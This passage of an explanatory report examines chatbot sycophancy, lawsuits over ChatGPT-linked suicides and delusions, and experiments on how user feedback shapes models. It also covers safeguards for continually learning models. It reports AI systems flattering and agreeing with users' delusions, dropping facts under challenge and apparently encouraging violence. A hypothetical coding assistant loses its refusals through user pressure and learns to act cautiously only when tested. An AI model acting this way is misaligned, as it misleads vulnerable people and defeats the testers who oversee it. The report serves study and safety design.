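Other cases are harder to interpret because the person was already ill. Nolan also describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. In April 2025 he reportedly came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. When he threatened violence, ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.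 His illness could have produced a different delusion without a chatbot, but ChatGPT may still have strengthened the one he had.

### The Raine case and the other lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from his family when he talked about his mental health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025).

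OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The two accounts are compatible on many facts. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still make things worse in its other messages, and those messages may do the most harm to someone who was already at risk.

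In February 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate the Raine and Brooks lawsuits with ten others. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) temporarily left out a thirteenth case because the court had no proof of proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raine family opposed it. The lawyers who requested it alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent, through heightened sycophancy, human-like displays of empathy, a tendency to prolong conversations, constant availability, and a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

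The litigation has since grown. In April a federal judge declined to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October eight more states sued, and four individuals filed new cases in San Francisco, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but they also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. The Raine case had apparently not reached a verdict by then, so its central allegations remain untested.

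A verdict for the families would not necessarily show that training on user feedback was to blame, because the complaints combine it with many other features. Their lawyers expect to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and obtain terabytes of records. These records could be more informative than a verdict, because they might include details of how the company trained the models the lawyers' clients used.

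### A shared delusion with a machine

Psychiatrists use the French term *folie à deux* ("madness of two") for a delusion that two closely connected people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues (2025) propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The person brings ordinary biases, such as a preference for evidence that confirms what they suspect. The chatbot tends to agree and adapts to what the person has written. Each reply strengthens the belief, the person restates it with more conviction, and the chatbot adapts to the more extreme conversation. As the relationship deepens, the person may see less of the friends who would have disagreed. The team thinks this can trigger or prolong psychiatric illness in extreme cases.

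A calculation with invented numbers shows how small exaggerations can add up. Suppose the chatbot always restates an idea 10% more strongly than the user put it, and the user then moves halfway towards that version. The user's conviction grows by 5% with each exchange and doubles after about 14 exchanges. If the chatbot instead restates the idea 10% more cautiously, the same user's conviction halves after about 14 exchanges. The user is equally impressionable in both cases, so the difference in outcome depends on whether the chatbot strengthens or weakens the idea.

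This loop runs inside a conversation, like the spirals that Chandra's team simulated. Judging by Sharma's data, some users appear to give such conversations a thumbs-up. If the company trains on those ratings, the conversations become part of a second, slower loop that affects other people.

Dohnány's team supports the hypothesis with simulations, which show that such amplification is possible but not that it explains real cases. Two members have seen similar patterns among patients in UK clinics, but the team acknowledges that causes are hard to infer from press reports. Sharma's logs fit the hypothesis for beliefs, which usually became more distorted as the conversation went on. They fit less well for value judgements and actions, where most people returned for similar responses.

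### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues reviewed 17 cases from news articles (described in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Some people believed they had a spiritual mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, others that the AI was conscious or divine, and others that it loved them. Several started with practical tasks and gradually became consumed.

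All of these are beliefs, whereas psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking, so some psychiatrists prefer to speak of delusions. The lawyers in the California cases use the term "AI-related delusional disorder" too broadly for it to be of much use in working out what went wrong. They apply it to all eight cases in their original request, including Adam Raine's, though reports of his parents' complaint describe isolation and suicide rather than delusions.

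A more serious doubt is whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. Mania can make people write for hours, sleep little and believe they have made great discoveries, so a long conversation with a chatbot may be an early symptom instead of a cause. This is possible even in people with no psychiatric history, because they may be having a first episode. Columbia Magazine describes dozens of reported cases in which heavy chatbot use was said to have "caused, or intensified" the illness. The claim that it intensified the illness is easier to defend, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could do harm even if it didn't start it. Clegg, in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, describes a simulation study in which every model tested sometimes failed to challenge delusional statements adequately.

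### Four possible causes in one conversation

Brooks's conversation took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update with the thumbs reward, so he was probably using the restored version, GG, or something close to it. The thumbs reward is therefore an unlikely cause, which complicates the common use of his case as an example of what training on approval does. User feedback remains a plausible cause, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies.

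The length of the conversation is another possible cause. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have drifted into absurdity and correcting course. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in long chats. Gemini may have helped Brooks partly because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him. But it can make the same mistake. In a test described by McGill University, researchers fed Gemini subtle delusions, and it ended by wishing them "profound clarity".

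Memory could carry a delusion from one chat to the next, as the plaintiffs allege, but a delusion can also continue through a single million-word conversation without stored notes. Sharma's team examined each conversation separately, so their study can't show whether memory made matters worse. The fourth possible cause is illness, which was documented in Taylor's case but not in Brooks's.

Several of these may have been necessary at once. OpenAI's tests show that the model matters. Clinicians who reviewed 677 difficult mental health replies found 39% fewer undesirable answers from its October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. A company could also give Brooks's messages to versions of the same model trained with and without user feedback, with memory on and off, and at different points in the conversation. This would test only the replies, because after the first few exchanges a different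 chatbot would have led Brooks to write different messages, and the transcript contains only the ones he wrote to ChatGPT.

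## Experiments with people

Randomised experiments can show how people's beliefs differ after using more or less agreeable chatbots, which a transcript like Allan Brooks's can't. Each experiment so far has tested one or two steps of the feedback loop, such as whether people reward flattery or whether it changes them.

### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. Among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what someone had done or planned to do, they calculated the share that approved. For 3,027 everyday questions, the human advice came from newspaper columnists and highly rated comments on Reddit.

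The paper says that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is in percentage points. On the everyday questions, people approved in 39% of the replies that took a side. The models approved in 77% to 94%, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025). The models' average works out at 87%, which is 48 points above the figure for people and more than twice as high. The technology news site The Decoder also reads the chart in percentage points. The figure of 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the results for two other sets of questions, which were 51 and 47.

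One of those sets contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. One author had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

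The other set had 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Approval averaged 47%, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba to 71% for DeepSeek's model.

These rates leave out most of the replies, because both people and models often gave practical help without taking a side. Across all replies to the everyday questions, GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39% and people in 12%, while two small models approved about as often as people or slightly less. People criticised in 19% of replies and GPT-5 in 4%. Much of the gap therefore arises because people are more willing to say that someone is wrong, and strangers on Reddit may be blunter than friends.

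### What agreement did to people

Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In one scenario, a man told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Participants read a reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong.

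In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
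| Scenarios, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The numbers are differences, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received agreement and people who received disagreement. Willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, improving the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

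The live chat was closest to real use and had the smallest effects. People probably hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. The researchers also chose fairly mild conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the result may not apply to a divorce or a family estrangement.

The size of the effects is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" rather than to give balanced advice. In the live chat, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 on average after approval and about 4.2 after disapproval. Every group received an AI's opinion, so the one-point difference may come from approval raising people's confidence, disapproval lowering it, or both.

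The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The agreeing chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at similar rates when given the same conversations without special instructions. A company that replaced a flattering model with an even-handed one should still expect a smaller change than these experiments found, unless the whole effect came from the chatbot's approval.

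Neither a friendlier tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI made a difference to people's judgements. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human adviser, yet it influenced them just as much. The influence was stronger among those who thought their adviser objective. In their written reflections on the live chat, people mentioned the AI's objectivity about as often when it had agreed with them (7%) as when it had disagreed (8%), so many did not recognise the flattery they received.

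Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Age, personality and familiarity with AI hardly altered the effects, although in one experiment people with favourable attitudes to AI became more convinced that they were right. The samples were too small to rule out a gameable 2% of people, since each group of about 400 would include only about eight of them. But a model can do this kind of harm without singling anyone out.

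### How the ratings would steer training

People whose adviser agreed with them rated the replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted the adviser more. In the first scenario experiment and the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using the AI again 13% higher. Cheng's team can attribute the higher ratings to the agreement because it assigned the replies at random. The thumbs-up patterns in Claude conversations are consistent with this result, but those replies were not randomly assigned.

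In the live chat, people who met with agreement rated quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who met with disagreement. The paper's margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the second about 59% of the time. A company could easily miss such a weak preference if it read a few dozen reviews, but a reward model trained on a million ratings would learn it.

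Return visits might strengthen the signal, but the participants only said they would return. Each also talked to just one version of the AI, so nobody chose flattery over an honest alternative. Tactful advice that recognised a person's feelings and still described the other side of the dispute might have been rated just as highly. The experiments show that people prefer agreement to condemnation, which is less troubling than if they preferred flattery to every kind of honesty.

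Training can also produce agreement indirectly. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

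In Cheng's experiment, a friendly tone had no effect on people's judgement, but the researchers kept the advice the same when they changed the tone. In the Oxford experiment, training changed the tone and the advice changed with it, so the two results need not conflict. A company that rewarded only warmth, as Meta's hearts partly did, could therefore end up with a model that agrees too much, even if users never rewarded agreement for its own sake.

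### Whether the effects build up

A single conversation cannot show whether the influence grows. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) studied a simple loop from people to a model and back to people. Participants briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants called 53% of all the groups sad.

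The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers. The model called 65% of the groups sad, because relying on people's slight bias helped it predict their noisy answers. New participants made the same judgements and saw the model's answers. Their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%, roughly twice the bias of the people whose answers had trained the model. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no comparable shift.

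A small shared error grew because a model learned it from one group and passed it on to another, without any flattery or reward for approval. The process can also help people, since participants in a related task became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm. The researchers did not retrain the model on the second group's answers, so the experiment covers only one turn of the loop and can't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

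Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a longer trial, in which 981 people used the chatbot every day for a month. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the trial as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

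The researchers had expected the humanlike voice to matter. The *Times* reported that it made no difference, but the paper reports that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, an advantage that faded among heavy users. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, including more loneliness and less contact with other people.

That last result is a correlation inside a randomised trial, though it is often cited as evidence of harm. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots. Participants averaged a little over five minutes of use a day, while Brooks averaged more than 14 hours, so the trial provides little evidence about extreme cases.

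Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. While a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed pattern to them can make one trait of its behaviour stronger or weaker. The researchers used such a pattern, called a steering vector, to set how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 3,532 people to different levels of this behaviour, some for a single session and others for a month.

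People found moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot the most appealing and became most attached to them. More strongly relationship-seeking versions did not increase attachment. Extensive use over the month had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, yet there were signs that people kept wanting the chatbot. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

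A company that ran A/B tests for appeal would probably settle on a moderate dose, because people like it best, and would unintentionally choose a version that also produces strong attachment. A reviewer looking for a blatantly clingy chatbot would find nothing alarming. But the lack of a discernible benefit does not show harm, and a month may be too short for either to appear. The researchers also fixed the dose in advance, so the chatbot did not adjust to each person's reactions.

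### Whether information about the user makes models more agreeable

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for the queries they would normally give an AI. They wrote 90 queries each on average, and the typical history was about 34,000 tokens long. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked them for advice on personal dilemmas, taken from the same kind of Reddit post that Cheng's team used.

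Each model answered with no history, with the user's full conversations, with a short memory profile drawn from them, or with artificial conversations unrelated to the user. Memory profiles increased over-agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile, but its agreement rose by 25% with the full conversations. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

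The artificial conversations raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout, more than half as much as the real ones did, so much of the effect in that model may come simply from having a long conversation in the input. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the artificial conversations raised agreement by only 9% and the profiles by 45%, which suggests that information about the person matters more in that model. Length can't explain the profiles' larger effect, because a profile is far shorter than two weeks of chat.

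In the same experiment, as mentioned earlier, models mirrored users' politics more only when the conversations revealed them. The models' explanations of political topics then moved closer to the user's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some users may welcome an explanation in familiar terms, but it becomes harmful when they mistake it for a neutral account, and Cheng's participants had trouble telling the two apart.

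Jain's team measured the models' replies, not their effects on users, and the advice concerned strangers' dilemmas. A model with notes about someone's marriage might behave differently when that person asks about the marriage. The result for GPT 5.1 is encouraging, because it means that memory need not make a model more agreeable. Fifty people agreed to take part and 38 provided usable data, which was too few to show whether the effect was concentrated in a few vulnerable users.

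### The disagreement over personalised persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether personal information helps an AI change people's minds. In the experiment, 900 people debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

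When GPT-4 had personal information about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no such information. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in 64.4% of cases (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without personal information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive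 also tended to make them less accurate.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 81.2% figure comes from comparing a personalised AI with a person, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had as a debater. Hackenburg's team isolated the effect of personalisation by comparing the same AI with and without personal information, and their sample was far larger. Their estimate is the better guide to how much a few personal details add to a political argument.

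Persuasion experiments are a poor guide to flattery, however, because the researchers choose the position that the AI must defend, and personal details only help with the wording. A flattering model takes its position from the user, so it needs some information about what the user believes or hopes. A small effect of personal details on persuasion is therefore compatible with the large effect of memory profiles on Gemini's agreement with users.

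The finding about training matters more for feedback loops. One method in Hackenburg's experiments trained a reward model on records of earlier conversations, including how far each person's opinion had moved. The AI then wrote several possible replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. So a model can learn from some people's reactions how to change the opinions of others, at least when its developers measure and reward that change directly. A company that rewards thumbs-ups isn't directly rewarding changes of opinion, and the experiments don't show whether this would also make its model more persuasive.

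### Sycophancy in newer models

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. For *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Stanford researchers Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by 30 September 2026.

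By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired and another 34% had weakened. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. One of the expired findings was that models tend to abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. Only three of the 50 findings had grown stronger, including that models give something, such as a poem, more praise when the user says they like it.

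This split fits the evidence from live training, because people can look up whether a fact is true but not how good a poem is. Queen and Zou did not investigate the causes, and better knowledge or reasoning could also explain why newer models hold on to facts.

An international study published two weeks later seems to contradict the finding about facts. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages for the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*. The models answered 90% of neutral questions about climate science correctly (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). But even the best often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed (UN News, republished by allAfrica, 2026).

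The two studies may both be right. When Queen and Zou call a finding expired, they are describing the trend across models, and some individual models can still show a strong effect. The climate study also covered more models and languages, and models may hold firm on a quiz question but give way on a subject that people argue about. The climate study is probably the better guide for anyone who asks an assistant about a politically disputed fact.

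Tests with several turns of conversation also find plenty of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), released in September, tests eight recent models in 390 conversations that tempt them to flatter and 110 in which warmth or support is appropriate. Failure rates on the first set ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the models failed in roughly half of the conversations or more. On the second set, seven of the eight were wrongly cold in at most 5.5% of conversations. The models therefore erred mostly towards flattery, as one would expect if training had favoured replies that please people.

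In *FIGS*, 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. A test of only one reply would miss nearly all of them. Language models played the users, though the sycophancy rates stayed stable across three user simulators. Telling the models to stick to the facts reduced the flattery, but it also made most of them withhold support that users deserved.

In Cheng's data, the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 depends heavily on the measure. On the statements about harmful actions, approval fell from 67% with GPT-4o to 57% with GPT-5 among replies that took a side. Across all replies, explicit approval fell by more than two thirds, from 14.5% to 4.4%, because GPT-5 also took a side much less often. On the everyday questions, explicit approval of people's plans rose from 19% to 39% of all replies, even though users complained that GPT-5 was colder than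 GPT-4o.

### The experiment that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no public experiment appears to have updated a model on a person's reactions for months and compared that person with a control group. Each existing study lacks at least one part of this design. Meta trained a chatbot on real reactions and tested it on randomly assigned users, but measured heart reactions, not well-being. Kirk's team followed people for a month, but their chatbot's behaviour stayed fixed. Hackenburg's team trained a model on some people's changes of opinion and tested it on other people, in single conversations.

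A full test would need at least two groups that start with the same model. The model would keep learning from one group's ratings and return visits, and would stay unchanged for the other. Researchers would measure participants' beliefs, relationships and dependence before, during and after the trial. A third group without a chatbot would show whether the unchanged model also had an effect.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on what share of them is at risk. Suppose the learning model worsens some outcome by half a standard deviation, but only in the 2% of users who are gameable. The average effect is then 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers could identify gameable people in advance and recruit only them, about 63 in each group would be enough. But an ethics committee would be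 unlikely to let researchers deliberately expose the most vulnerable people to a system they expected to do harm.

AI companies already run A/B tests on enough users for the larger version of the experiment. They would have to measure users' well-being as well as their usual clicks and visits, and run the test for months instead of days.

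## Safeguards and rules

Companies and lawmakers are choosing safeguards before anyone has measured how a chatbot that keeps learning from its users affects those users. Many of these safeguards rely on testing a model before its release, so they weaken as releases become more frequent.

### When the tested model is no longer in use

Cursor can release a new version of its model every five hours, which would add up to about 67 versions in two weeks. If outside experts spent two weeks testing one version, customers would have stopped using it long before the experts could report. Cursor runs its own tests before each release, but they have to fit into the five-hour cycle.

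The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes. After release, users sometimes argue with its refusals. Some say they are security professionals who need the code to test a system's defences, and many are annoyed developers trying to get work done. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who argue usually have legitimate reasons, and after thousands of conversations it refuses less. The testers' findings about its refusals no longer hold, even though nobody has attacked it.

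More feedback would not necessarily fix this. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who argue with a refusal have a good reason and the other two want to break into somebody's computer. All 100 are pleased when CodeBot gives in, so it can't learn to tell them apart from their reactions. The two attackers' victims aren't users, so they leave no ratings.

CodeBot might also pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and respond more cautiously only to those. Frequent retesting helps, but it also gives a model that learns from all its conversations more test questions to learn from.

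Stored notes make testing harder too, even if the weights never change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that testers can put a new model through thousands of artificial situations but can't easily reproduce months of memory. In real use, a note affects the model's advice, the advice affects what the user does, and the result becomes another note. This problem is more urgent than CodeBot's because millions of people already use personalised chatbots with memory.

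The essay's larger concern is that developers choose a model's training tasks before release but have much less control over what it learns from afterwards. A model that learns on the job will come to behave in whatever way scores well at that job. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour becoming less honest about how they spend their time. If many copies of a model share notes or updates, a bad habit in one copy could spread to the others. The essay describes these risks as much more severe when there is no limit on how far updates can move the model from the tested version, and when people can't read what it has learned.

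The same essay names several benefits. Notes in ordinary language give a monitor something to inspect besides the model's actions. A developer who sees a model misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could retrain it quickly, which might work better than the common practice of adding another instruction. A model with a record of its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest. But according to the essay, a method that is good at teaching new skills will not necessarily be as good at teaching better behaviour.

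Full continual learning was still mostly a prospect in late 2026. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and none appears to have announced one by early December 2026. According to the LessWrong essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model with unbounded, unreadable updates, though competition could change their minds. Retraining in batches, as Cursor does, causes a milder version of the problem, because each release is a fixed model that people can test.

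### Changing the reward

If companies asked users to rate a reply a week or a month later, users would have time to see whether the advice worked. Someone who regretted sending a message written by a chatbot could then give the reply a low rating. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but no company appears to have published a live trial comparing a chatbot trained on delayed ratings with one trained on immediate ones.

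Delayed ratings would miss lasting false beliefs. In the Claude data, approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and those users might well still approve a month later. Delayed ratings would also leave out people who had given up on the product, but would probably include dependent users. Carroll and colleagues showed that counting later satisfaction also rewards a system for changing people slowly, which training on single replies does not.

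Delayed ratings also conflict with rapid updates. If a company releases a new model every five hours, a rating that arrives after 30 days applies to a model 144 releases old, and Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version. A company could train a reward model to predict the later rating from the conversation, which would provide a score immediately. But the main model could then learn to exploit the reward model's errors, much as version 12 of Meta's characters did.

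A simpler safeguard is a cap on the weight of users' reactions. Let w be that weight, and suppose the reward is

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval.

Suppose honest advice scores 0.1 higher than flattery for quality, and flattery scores 0.3 higher for approval from gameable users. If the reward gives approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, flattery earns more when 0.3w > 0.1(1 − w), or w > 0.25. Honest advice therefore stays ahead at a weight of 0.1 but not at 0.3. If both get the same quality score, any weight on approval above zero favours flattery. In tests by Sharma's team, Anthropic's reward model came close to scoring them equally.

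Meta's trial with hearts provides some evidence on caps. The lighter weight reduced helpfulness much less than the heavier one, and also produced a smaller rise in hearts. But unsafe replies became about equally common with either weight, so a cap doesn't shrink every side effect in proportion.

A company that ignored users' reactions might still have a sycophantic model. Yang and Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every major stage of training. Sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began, when the models had learned only from large amounts of text and then from example answers. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

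Their result doesn't show that feedback loops are harmless, because a later stage of training can amplify a habit that an earlier one created. In the earlier calculation with a penalty for drift, training on approval had little effect on a model that almost never validated anyone to begin with. Cleaning up the earlier training data could therefore make later training on users' reactions safer. To do this, companies would have to find the examples that teach flattery. Yang and Zehr try to find them by scoring each stage's data against patterns inside the model that are associated with sycophancy.

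### Blocking a release on a sycophancy test

OpenAI also promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when users like the new version. This rule only works if testing detects the bad behaviour. Nearly all the failures in *FIGS* came after the first reply, so tests need to include conversations of several turns. They also need to include users with stored notes, as the simulation in which 2% of users were gameable showed.

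An average can hide the problem. In the calculation with a weak penalty for drift, the model at first validated all users 10% of the time. By the end, it validated gameable users 69% of the time and everyone else 1.5% of the time. The average across all users still fell to about 2.9%, so a company that tested it on a representative sample would record a large improvement and release the model.

A rule that each version must be no worse than the last could miss a gradual decline. Most of the models in *FIGS* failed about half of the 390 tempting conversations. If a company ran a test of that size on two versions independently, chance alone could produce a difference of up to seven percentage points. Six successive releases could therefore each be two points worse and still pass, for a total decline of 12 points. Comparing every candidate with the same old version would catch this, but the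 company would have to keep that version and stop its developers from training on the test.

A sycophancy test can also reward stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on multiple-choice questions. It added a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct and varied who made the claim. The models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, far more often than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

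In some trials, the team also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, but the user's false claim swayed them about as much as before. So on factual questions, much of what people call sycophancy may be a failure to weigh evidence rather than an attempt to please. The result may not extend to praise for a poem or advice about a marriage, which have no textbook answer and where approval may matter more.

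In a further comparison, the suggested answer was right for half of the questions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78%. A sycophancy test would clearly favour Opus 5, which was harder to mislead. But Opus 5 was also harder to correct, adopting suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

Instructing models not to give in to the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues then found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. This greatly reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but it also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that fixes should preserve the ability to respond to such corrections. A release test should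 therefore measure both whether a model resists unsupported claims and whether it accepts well-supported ones.

Rephrasing a user's message may be an easier way to reduce sycophancy than retraining the model. *Ask don't tell*, a study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared questions with other ways of phrasing the same point and used the results to design ways of reducing sycophancy. For example, an assistant could turn "I'm sure my sister is in the wrong" into a question before answering it. This would not fix a training reward that keeps making the next version more likely to agree with users.

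### Limiting, recording and containing what a model learns

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined and trigger new tests if it moved too far. That distance has to be measured from the tested version, not the previous release. If a new version came out every five hours and each could comply with harmful requests 0.1 percentage points more often than the last, the rate could rise by 14 points in a month.

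Nobody has a settled way to measure that distance. A large change in how the system treats 2% of users looks small in an average across all users. A tight bound also blocks useful learning, so companies would face pressure to loosen it.

The group also proposes keeping a detailed log of what a model learned from its users, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour. A log might have helped OpenAI work out which of its changes had made GPT-4o sycophantic, but OpenAI would still have had to decide which earlier version to restore. Such logs would also contain material from private conversations, which makes them hard to reconcile with a user's wish to delete those conversations.

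A third approach separates the parts of a system that learn from the parts that implement safe behaviour. Current models don't have this separation. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same weights as later training on users' reactions, so the later training may gradually undo the earlier training. The small add-ons in *Beyond Retrieval* come closer, because they leave the shared model fixed and a company can delete each user's add-on separately. But the add-on still affects the final reply, so the system's behaviour can change even when the shared model doesn't.

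*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests two more ways to contain learning. A company could withhold an update whenever a monitor rejects the conversation behind it, or add a little training on the model's intended character before each day's release. Williams and colleagues tried a filter similar to the first, but it failed in simulation when the model extrapolated from milder replies. They also tried mixing in safety examples, which is similar to the second, but this barely reduced harm in the therapy setting. Updates stored as text are easier to control because a filter can check them and a developer can delete them.

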